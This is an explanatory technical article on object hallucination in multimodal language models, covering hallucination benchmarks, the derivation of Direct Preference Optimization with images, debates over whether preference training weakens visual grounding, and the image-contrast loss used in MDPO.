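# Vision-oriented contrastive objectives for reducing hallucination in multimodal language models

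## Object hallucination, its measures, and preference training

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Object hallucination occurs when the model mentions an object that is not in the image. For example, a model describing a photograph of a kitchen might correctly name the refrigerator, oven and sink, but add a toaster that is not there. Calling the white refrigerator red is an attribute error, and putting the sink on the wrong side of the oven is a relation error. These are distinct from object hallucination, and several common measures ignore them.

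Vision-oriented contrastive objectives, one proposed remedy for hallucination, train a model to assign a higher probability to a correct response when given the original image than when given an altered one. Developers usually add them to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Most of the evidence about these objectives comes from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and may not apply to larger commercial systems.

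### How a toaster gets into the description

Most open models in this literature have three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each summarising one patch. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the image vectors and the prompt as one sequence and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

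LLaVA, an open model on which much of this research builds, connects a pre-trained CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna through a single linear layer (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the later LLaVA-1.5, which also pairs CLIP with Vicuna, and the 3-billion-parameter Bunny, which joins a SigLIP encoder to the language model Phi-2.

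Some notation will serve throughout. Write $m$ for the image, $x$ for the text prompt, $y$ for a correct response and $y'$ for a rejected one. A manipulated image $m'$ is a second image, which researchers make by altering $m$ or choose because it differs from $m$. The model $\pi$ gives a response a probability that is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log \pi(y \mid m, x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid m, x, y_{<t})$$

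Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Each token therefore depends on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. The model's language prior is what it would predict from the text alone. After "a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a sink and a", the prior favors "toaster", because many sentences that begin this way mention one. If the image shows no toaster, the image vectors should lower the probability of that word. When their influence on the token is too weak, the model follows the prior and writes "toaster" anyway.

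In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation on the captioning systems of the time. They trained one predictor on only the preceding words and another on only the image, then compared the systems' errors with each predictor's guesses. Systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only predictor's guesses. The word "kitchen" often came just before a false "sink", and "sitting" before a false dining table. One false object sometimes led to another, and when the researchers blocked the false word, the rest of the caption changed 47.3% of the time.

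Those captioners were small recurrent networks, but newer models show similar behaviour. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave a model a picture of a knife and a plate, along with a sentence that broke off after "knife and". When they added a certain amount of noise to the picture, "fork" became more likely than the correct "plate". The noise had weakened the visual evidence, so the model relied more on the common phrase "knife and fork".

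*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared how often models falsely mention a scene's ten most common objects across all test images and in images of that scene. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the rate rose from 18.9% overall to 23.9% in kitchens, and from 25.2% overall to 41.8% in living rooms. The rate didn't rise in every case (for example, it fell in bathrooms for Qwen-VL, another open model), but averaged over the four scenes, it was higher within the scene for every model compared.

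Rohrbach and colleagues name two main causes of false objects: the prior and visual misclassification. An encoder that represents a bread bin as something like a toaster is an example of the second. Training that strengthens the influence of the image should therefore help most when the encoder represents the scene correctly but the language model underuses that information.

### Counting false objects

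The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It comes at two levels:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{responses with at least one false object}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The subscripts stand for "instance" and "sentence". Present-day models are scored on whole responses, so $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is the response-level score and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ the object-level score. Lower is better for both. The test images come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and only its 80 object categories count. A synonym list maps words to categories, such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if the image's labels or human-written captions include it. Rohrbach and colleagues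 found that using only one of these sources produced false alarms.

The caption "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a sink and a toaster", for the photograph without a toaster, mentions four COCO objects. One is false, so $\text{CHAIR}_i = 1/4 = 0.25$, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1 because the caption contains at least one false object. "Kitchen" is not counted because COCO has no such category. For the same reason, adding an imaginary kettle or giving the refrigerator the wrong colour would not change either score.

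The bigger weakness is that a caption can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. The caption "A kitchen with a refrigerator" scores a perfect zero at both levels even though it leaves out two of the three objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. In the example, recall falls from 3/3 to 1/3.

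Length also makes CHAIR scores hard to compare across papers. In 2018 the captions were single sentences of about nine words, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a false object on the standard test set. Researchers now ask for detailed descriptions, which have more chances to include at least one false object. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random COCO images and allows up to 512 new tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same limit. Zhou and colleagues report a response-level score of 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but this does not mean that the model recognises objects less well than a captioner from 2018. A CHAIR score is informative mainly when compared with a baseline that uses the same images, prompt and length limit.

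Object HalBench is meant to make the CHAIR procedure more stable. In Yu and colleagues' version, a model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from the descriptions. They found this more accurate than matching words against a list. The denominator of the response-level rate differs slightly from the original CHAIR's because it includes only responses that mention a COCO object, so descriptions with no objects don't improve a model's score. A cautious description that names only the refrigerator still scores well, and the benchmark remains limited to COCO's categories.

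Even here, results for the same model differ between papers. In the *MDPO* experiments, Wang and colleagues measured hallucination rates for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 of 54.7% at response level and 15.9% at object level. They also reprint earlier results for the model of 53.6% and 25.2%. The response-level figures are close, but the object-level figures differ so much that a change of evaluation setup alone could make a method appear to remove a third of the false mentions.

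AMBER puts coverage into the benchmark itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and labelled the visible objects in each, down to the floor and the carpet, from a vocabulary of 337 categories. In the generative part the model receives the instruction "Describe this image." Four scores follow for each response, and the benchmark averages them over all images:

- CHAIR is the share of the mentioned objects that are false.
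- Cover is the share of the labelled objects that the response mentions.
- Hal is 1 if the response contains any false object and 0 otherwise.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of tempting absentees, which annotators drew up for each image.

Suppose the labels for the kitchen are refrigerator, oven, sink, window, floor and cupboard, and the toaster is on the list of absent objects. The caption above then has a CHAIR of 25%, a Cover of 3/6 or 50%, a Hal of 1 and a Cog of 25%. AMBER's CHAIR is object-level, although some papers label it $\text{CHAIR}_s$.

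Models can rank differently depending on the score. In the original tests, GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 multimodal model, had a lower CHAIR score than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and far higher coverage (Cover, 67.1% against 49.4%), but more of its responses contained at least one false object (Hal, 30.7% against 23.6%) because it mentioned more objects. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, coverage and hallucination rose together, so a fall in Hal can't be judged an improvement without checking Cover.

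AMBER's other part consists of yes/no questions: 4,924 about the existence of objects, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. These questions cover attribute and relation errors, which CHAIR leaves out, but AMBER does not check the colours or positions in a free description. Every existence question is about an absent object ("Is there a toaster in this image?"), so a model that always answered "no" would get all of them right. It would get some of the attribute and relation questions wrong, because the answer to some of those is "yes". In the generative part, the software that picks out nouns can mistake the "water" in "water bottle" for a separate, false object.

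MMHal-Bench tests question answering with 96 questions, each about a different image. Sun and colleagues wrote questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that do not exist. "What colour is the toaster?" would be a question of this last type for the kitchen photograph. They kept questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, so the set is harder than a random sample. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 2 if it contains a hallucination and from 3 to 6 if it does not, with higher ratings in each range for more informative answers. Papers report the average rating and the share of answers with hallucinations.

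The judge in this procedure receives the names of some objects in the image and a human-written answer, but not the image itself. Sun and colleagues found that its judgments matched people's in 94% of cases for two models. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable, because the text leaves out much of what the images show, and had people assess hallucination instead. Short or evasive answers can also score well, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. For a rate near 55%, the sampling error alone is about five points, so small gains on the benchmark are weak evidence by themselves.

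*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing visual grounding, which is how much a model's answers depend on the image. It contains 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. People edited 181 of the images by hand, often to change the correct answer. For example, a model can answer from memory whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, but that answer may be wrong for an altered map. Besides overall accuracy, the benchmark reports the share of figures for which a model answers every question correctly, and the share of questions it answers correctly under every version of the image. This last score, question-pair accuracy, is demanding because a model that relies on its language prior gives the same answer even when the edit changes the correct one, and so fails the pair. GPT-4V reached 31.42% on it in 2023, and the other models in the original comparison stayed below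 16%. But the benchmark relies heavily on charts, tables, maps, mathematics and optical illusions, so a model could improve on it and still describe objects that are absent from ordinary photographs.

### Direct Preference Optimization with an image

Preference training starts from comparisons between descriptions. For the kitchen photograph, $y$ might be the description that stops after the sink and $y'$ the one that goes on to the toaster. DPO turns many such pairs into a training loss, and the derivation of that loss determines what it can compare. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss for text, where the only input is the prompt $x$.

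The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

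Next comes the question of what the best model would be if the reward were known. The usual aim is a high average reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen starting model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of straying, which the method measures by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. For any response $u$, the solution is

$$\pi^*(u \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,u)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{u}\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,u)}{\beta}\right)$$

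The formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Calculating $Z(x)$ requires far too much computation because it sums over every possible response.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

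The first term is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to that under the reference model. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the input but not on the response.

For a multimodal model the input is the pair $(m, x)$, and the partition function becomes $Z(m,x)$. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, and subtract the two rewards that the Bradley-Terry model needs:

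$$r(m,x,y) - r(m,x,y') = \big[\hat r(m,x,y) + \beta \log Z(m,x)\big] - \big[\hat r(m,x,y') + \beta \log Z(m,x)\big]$$

The two $Z$ terms are identical and cancel, because both responses share one image and one prompt. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, stress this condition, since a comparison between two images does not meet it and the consequences are in dispute. What remains is the response-contrast loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice:

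$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m,x,y')\big)$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the correct kitchen description by 2 and lowers that of the toaster version by 3. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, the model gives the correct preference a probability of 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47.

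Each training step raises the likelihood of $y$ and lowers that of $y'$, weighted by $\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y') - \hat r(m,x,y)\big)$. The weight starts at one half, approaches one when $y'$ has a much higher reward than $y$, and approaches zero when $y$ has a much higher reward than $y'$. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

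Zhou and colleagues created preference pairs by having GPT-4V insert plausible mistakes into 17,000 existing answers, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) provides more than 120,000 ranked pairs for images, video and safety. Yu and colleagues had people correct the false passages in a model's own responses, so that $y$ and $y'$ differ only where the error was. This suits the loss well because tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both responses and cancel out, so the training signal comes only from the first difference and what follows it.

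Yu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on ordinary question-answering data and on corrected responses to 1,400 prompts, using a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected passages. This reduced the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 50.5% to 12.2%. Human raters found hallucinations of any type in 74.7% of the original model's responses to a separate set of 146 items, compared with 55.5% of the final model's. Training on the question-answering data alone lowered this rate to 65.1%, half of the total improvement, and replacing the DPO variant with standard DPO gave 57.5%. The final model's rate on Object HalBench was also slightly lower than GPT-4V's 13.6%, but GPT-4V's responses mentioned 2.1 times as many objects.

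## Why preference training can leave the image unused

The response-contrast loss falls whenever the model's preference for $y$ over $y'$ grows, whatever the reason. Suppose the rejected descriptions in a training set mention toasters more often than the correct ones. A model can lower its loss by making "toaster" less likely in every description of a kitchen, even when the image shows one. The image is part of the input, but the model can rank the pair without using it.

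Wang and colleagues, who developed the MDPO training method, argue that a model can learn which response is better without regard to the image. They call this an unconditional preference. Their remedy is to add a comparison between images, so the case for it depends partly on whether their diagnosis is right.

### Training with the images removed

To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Bunny with ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs with responses from 12 multimodal models. They then repeated the training with every image removed from the data. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

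This suggests that the images added little to what Bunny learned from DPO. The trained model may still use images when it answers questions, because Bunny could already do so before preference training, and a round of training on text would not necessarily erase that ability.

Ordinary DPO also improved Bunny very little, raising its average rating from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowering its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two of the 96 questions. The ratings rose by 16 points in total, with a gain of 24 on the 12 questions about the environment of a scene and a loss of 8 across the other seven categories. If the ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of about 2, the sampling error of the average is about 0.2, which is more than the average gain of 0.17. Because DPO with images barely improved on no DPO, DPO without images can match it by also teaching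 the model almost nothing.

MMHal-Bench is a noisy measure for such a comparison. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran several hallucination benchmarks twice on 20 checkpoints of open models from nine families. The two sets of MMHal-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.88, the lowest of the benchmarks they examined, and the correlation with human judgments was 0.75. Two versions of one model usually differ by much less than checkpoints from different families, so the same noise matters more when comparing them.

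AMBER, which has about ten times as many images, would have been a better test. On AMBER, ordinary DPO lowered the share of Bunny's responses with a false object from 64.9% to 58.9%, while coverage fell only slightly, from 75.6% to 74.1%. If training without images produced the same improvement on AMBER, the case for unconditional preferences would be much stronger.

### What the perplexity of a caption shows

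Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, looked for neglect of the image in a model before any preference training. They drew 1,000 examples from CounterCurate, a collection of image pairs that differ in some detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. For each caption they measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable:

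$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{input}, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the caption. Caption perplexity was lowest with no image, higher with the contradictory image, and highest with the matching image, although one would expect the matching image to give the lowest.

Low perplexity without an image is weaker evidence that a model neglects images than it seems, because perplexity averages over every token and most tokens don't depend on the picture. Suppose that, for a ten-token caption of a dog, adding the matching photograph raises the log-probability of "dog" by 2 but lowers that of each other token by 0.3, because the model favors longer, chattier answers when it has an image. The total falls by 0.7 and perplexity rises by about 7%, even though the model has used the photograph to identify the animal as a dog. Comparing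 the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" at that position, with and without the image, would show whether the image matters.

In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) measured how much the image helps predict each token, using a heavily blurred picture as the "no image" case. In the training data of LLaVA-1.5, the real image lowered the loss on "black" by 6.08 and on "white" by 3.59, but on "a" by only 0.03. Most COCO captions were easier to predict with the true image. For one caption about a white cat, the gain was 0.92 with the matching picture, 0.41 with a picture of a differently coloured cat, and −0.52 with a picture of a dog, which made the caption harder to predict than the blur did. Wu and colleagues expected this order but did not find it.

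The two teams measured different things. Lee and Hwang used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at an early stage, when it had trained only on image-caption pairs and would be expected to produce short captions. They also found that images often made the answers in two question-answering benchmarks harder to predict. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, the gain in predictability from the image centred on zero, although nobody could answer these questions reliably from the text alone. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that the image is irrelevant to the task.

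Removing the image also shortens the input and shifts the position of every later token. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, avoid this by substituting a uniform grey image of the same size. In their small models, with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters and no separate image encoder, the real image lowered the loss on captions by 18% to 25% relative to the grey one. On images of documents, the loss fell by 0.83 over most of training, but substituting the grey image never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all of that progress was in language, so a falling training loss is poor evidence that a model is learning to use the image, and the same caution applies to DPO.

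These objections don't apply to one part of Wu and colleagues' result. The matching and contradictory conditions both include an image, so the input format doesn't explain why the matching image did worse than the contradictory one. Image style may play some part, since one picture in most CounterCurate pairs is synthetic, but the result does suggest weak grounding in the model they tested. That model had not yet gone through preference training, so DPO can't be the cause.

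### Two forms of visual insensitivity

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, put the diagnosis into mathematical form. They start from how much an image $m$ changes the log-probability of a response $u$:

$$\ell(m;u) = \log \pi(u \mid m,x) - \log \pi(u \mid x)$$

The model's preference for the correct response over the rejected one then splits into a part that comes from the text and a part that the image adds:

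$$G(m) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid m,x)}{\pi(y' \mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)}}_{\Delta_{\text{text}}} + \underbrace{\ell(m;y) - \ell(m;y')}_{\Delta_{\text{image}}(m)}$$

Across-image insensitivity means that $G(m)$ and $G(m')$ are nearly equal even though $m$ fits the correct response better than $m'$. The text part is the same for both images, so the image parts must be nearly equal too. In the kitchen example, the model would prefer the description without the toaster about as strongly if someone covered the worktop.

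Within-image insensitivity means that even the original image does little to separate the two responses. Feng and colleagues derive it from across-image insensitivity and one more assumption, that the manipulated image changes the probability of either response by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in log terms. The image part for $m'$ is then at most $2\varepsilon$ in size. If the image parts for $m$ and $m'$ differ by at most $\delta$, it follows that

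$$|\Delta_{\text{image}}(m)| \le \delta + 2\varepsilon$$

(The published condition limits the difference between the two images in one direction only. The conclusion needs a limit in both directions, since otherwise the original image could strongly favor the wrong response.)

These results describe an insensitive model, but they assume such cases exist rather than deriving them from DPO. Feng and colleagues also infer that $G(m)$ must be near zero in an insensitive model, which doesn't follow. If the image part is zero, $G(m)$ equals $\Delta_{\text{text}}$, which can be large. An insensitive model that favors the correct description by 3 log units from the text alone will rank the pair correctly with the right photograph, the wrong photograph or none.

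The empirical evidence comes from 200 samples, each with an original image and a copy that lacks key visual content. The plot represents each image by the language model's internal vector at the last token. In LLaVA, the originals and the altered copies largely overlapped both before and after DPO. But the two groups can overlap even when every image's vector shifts a little in response to the alteration, because photographs differ from one another far more than each differs from its altered copy. And since the overlap was present before DPO, the plot supports the claim that DPO failed to fix the model's insensitivity to the image better than the claim that DPO caused it.

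### Context blindness

A second diagnosis from 2026 sounds similar but concerns a different input. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, gave models an image, a question and an accurate caption $c$ of the image, and asked whether the caption strengthened the preference for the correct response. Their measure, Contextual Preference Gain, is the difference in reward margin with and without the caption, where the margin $\hat M$ is the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$:

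$$\text{CPG} = \hat M(m,x,c) - \hat M(m,x)$$

After the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was trained with DPO and two of its variants, the gains measured on 2,000 training examples clustered near zero for all three methods. Across a range of models, higher gains were associated with lower hallucination rates.

A gain near zero doesn't show that a model neglects the image, because the context here is the caption, and a model that reads the image well has little use for a caption of it. The gain is also relative to the reference model. Ko and colleagues' appendix shows that it equals $\beta$ times the *change* in how much the caption helps to separate the two responses. A gain of zero therefore means that training didn't change the model's use of the caption, which might have been high or low.

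The results from Ko and colleagues give another reason to doubt their description of this kind of training as insensitive to captions, because including captions made a large difference. On Object HalBench, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 52.7% of responses before training, 27.4% after DPO without captions, and 5.9% after DPO on the same data with captions in the input.

The proposed remedy adds two terms to the DPO loss. One raises the Contextual Preference Gain, and the other applies DPO to the input without the caption, so that the model can't enlarge the gain merely by ranking responses badly in that case. With both terms, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 5.9% to 4.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-VL, though the Qwen2-VL improvement amounts to only about three responses on a benchmark of 300 images. Adding only the term that raises the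 gain left LLaVA-1.5 at 5.9% and made Qwen2-VL worse, at 3.5%, which suggests that a low gain is not itself the cause of hallucination.

Ko and colleagues also tried degrading the image instead of the caption, which tests visual grounding more directly. Removing the image or adding noise to it worked about as well on Object HalBench (1.6% and 1.7%). On AMBER, though, about 18% of responses contained a false object with either method, slightly more than the 17.5% for DPO with captions alone.

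### From text shortcuts to weaker grounding

Behind these diagnoses lies an argument with four premises:

1. Text alone is enough to rank most of the response pairs.
2. Preference training uses that shortcut.
3. The trained model therefore grounds its answers less in the image.
4. Comparing images during training would correct this.

The evidence for the first is very good. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which score responses, on three preference datasets: VLFeedback (the data behind Silkie), POVID (Zhou and colleagues' answers with inserted mistakes) and RLHF-V (Yu and colleagues' human corrections). They built the reward models from the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and tested each on held-out pairs from its own training dataset, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

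| Dataset | Images in training and test | Images in training only | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

A scorer that never received an image was at most 1.7 points less accurate than one that always did. Length partly explains this, since the preferred response is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and shorter in most POVID pairs. But accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. In POVID, the inserted mistakes often come with details the question didn't ask for, and a model can learn to penalise these details without checking them against the image.

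The table also supports the second premise. Scorers trained with images lost less than 5 points when the images were removed at test time. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on pairs from the training dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. On those unfamiliar pairs, the scorers with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate where a text-only scorer failed than where it succeeded. These scorers are separate reward models, so the finding applies to DPO only by analogy. The analogy is close because DPO fits the same kind of pairwise preference, and Ko and colleagues note that its loss can approach zero without any contribution from the context.

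The most doubtful step in the argument is the conclusion that grounding weakens. A model that learns nothing new about images does not necessarily become worse at using them, and a text shortcut can even reduce hallucination. If rejected descriptions tend to add typical but absent objects, a model can learn to avoid such additions, which corrects its language prior without improving its vision. RLHF-V seems to be an example. Most of its pairs can be ranked correctly from the text alone, yet Yu and colleagues' model hallucinated less with standard DPO on those corrections than with question-answering training alone. Bunny's ratings on questions with false premises also rose after DPO, from 0.83 to 1.50, although greater reliance on the text should have made it accept more of those premises.

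Some evidence suggests that preference training can make a model rely less on images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a test in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL received conflicting evidence as text and as an image. Before DPO, the model mostly followed whichever came second. After DPO on 1,834 pairs, it followed the text even more when the text came second, and followed the image slightly less when the image came second. However, the pairs came from a dataset of deliberately altered answers, and the training may have been meant to reduce the model's trust in misleading images.

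Off-policy data may also explain DPO's poor results. Silkie's responses came from a dozen models, and Bunny would have been unlikely to write many of them itself. Training on them may teach Bunny other models' phrasing without correcting its own typical errors. Training with and without images would then give similar results, even if the model's use of images had not changed. The OPA-DPO paper takes this view and builds its method around on-policy data. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies.

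Removing the image comparison from MDPO lowered Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating from 2.96 to 2.36, a much larger difference than in the no-image test. Other changes also help. Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with plain DPO on pairs whose responses differ in one visual detail, and its rating rose from 2.16 to 2.45. Training with the same loss on the Silkie data instead lowered it to 2.06. However, they used a lower learning rate for the new pairs and reported each method's best checkpoint, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues kept their datasets and gave more weight to the pairs that a text-only scorer got wrong. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% without a second image.

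An image comparison doesn't guarantee better grounding either. Feng and colleagues call their combined loss a provable cure for both forms of insensitivity because it makes the correct response more likely under the original image than under the altered one, but this can happen without the image helping the model reject an incorrect response. Suppose that restoring the original kitchen photograph raises the log-probabilities of the correct description and the toaster version by 2 each. The image comparison succeeds, and the response comparison can succeed through $\Delta_{\text{text}}$, even though the photograph does not make the model favor the correct description over the toaster version.

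## The loss that compares one response under two images

The image comparison in MDPO keeps the prompt and the correct response the same and changes only the picture. In the kitchen example, training should make the description "a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink" more likely given the original photograph than given a crop that has lost the sink. The image-contrast loss builds this comparison from the implicit rewards of DPO:

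$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m',x,y)$$

$$\hat r(m,x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the implicit reward of the correct response $y$ given the original image $m$, minus its implicit reward given the manipulated image $m'$. The rejected response $y'$ does not appear. The formula also omits the partition functions $Z(m,x)$ and $Z(m',x)$, although they differ and so don't cancel as the partition functions in DPO do.

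Wang and colleagues introduced the loss in 2024 under the name conditional preference optimization. Liu and colleagues call it a vision-oriented contrastive objective, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, call it visual preference DPO. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) use it as the objective of Image-DPO, which they proposed in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*. Their main formula omits the logarithms, but the derivation in their appendix includes them. The "image-side loss" in *OViP* (2025) is a variant that also keeps the prompt and the response the same but adds a term for the response's probability without any image.

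### The parts of the loss and its gradient

The sigmoid in this loss gives the probability that the original image matches a given response better than the other image does, whereas in DPO it gives the probability that one response is preferred to another.

The role of the reference model is easier to see after rearranging the terms. Let $S$ be the image gap, meaning how much more likely the response is under the original image than under the manipulated one, in log units:

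$$S_\pi = \log \pi(y \mid m,x) - \log \pi(y \mid m',x), \qquad u = \beta\,(S_\theta - S_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss therefore depends on how much the gap has grown since the start of training, not on its size. Even if the reference model assigned the description 20 times the probability with the original photograph, $u$ starts at zero. The gap can also start out negative. Wu and colleagues found captions more predictable, on average, with a contradictory image than with the matching one. Suppose training moves the gap for such a caption from −10 to −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, $u$ is then 0.7 and the loss is well below its starting value, but the caption is still about 20 times as likely with the contradictory image.

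The coefficient $\beta$ determines how large a change in the gap must be to count as a large reward difference. Wang and colleagues use 0.1, so a change of 7 log units gives $u = 0.7$ and a loss of 0.40. At $\beta = 1$, the same change would give $u = 7$ and a loss below 0.001, and training would nearly stop at that point.

The gradient has the same form as the one that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO, with a second image in the place of the second response:

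$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m',x)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the response up under the original image and down under the manipulated one. The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, but it affects the weight $\sigma(-u)$ through $u$. At the start of training, that weight is one half for every pair, whether the manipulated image lacks the sink or only a strip of ceiling. As in DPO, the weight shrinks as $u$ grows but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further.

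Both pushes act on the same words in the same network, which gives the loss its main advantage over ordinary DPO. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, show this by splitting the implicit reward into a part $\bar r$ that depends only on what the two inputs share and a remainder $\delta$ that depends on the image:

$$\hat r(m,x,y) = \bar r(x,y) + \delta(m,x,y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \delta(m,x,y) - \delta(m',x,y)$$

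The shared part cancels in $u$. For example, making "toaster" rarer in every description of a kitchen doesn't change $u$ if it affects the correct description equally under both images. In the response-contrast loss, however, $\bar r(x,y) - \bar r(x,y')$ remains, and a model can increase it using the text alone.

This argument rules out shortcuts in the text but not in the image. If every manipulated image is blurred and the originals are not, the model can lower the loss by detecting blur.

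### Two routes to the same loss

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training has raised the log-probability of the correct description by 2 given the original image and lowered it by 5 given the manipulated one. Then

$$u = 0.1 \times \big(2 - (-5)\big) = 0.7, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.40, \qquad \sigma(-0.7) \approx 0.33$$

The model now gives the original image a 67% probability of being the better match. The next step on this pair has about two thirds of the initial weight.

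Now suppose instead that the log-probability has fallen by 3 given the original image and by 10 given the manipulated one. The difference is again 7, so nothing in the loss or its weight distinguishes the two cases:

| Log ratio, original image | Log ratio, manipulated image | $u$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-u)$ | Likelihood of the correct response given the original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
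| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | unchanged |
| +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 7.4 times as high |
| −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | one twentieth as high |

In the last row, the correct description has become much less likely for the photograph it describes. The lost probability has gone to other responses, possibly including the version with the toaster. The loss contains only $y$, so it doesn't show which responses gained.

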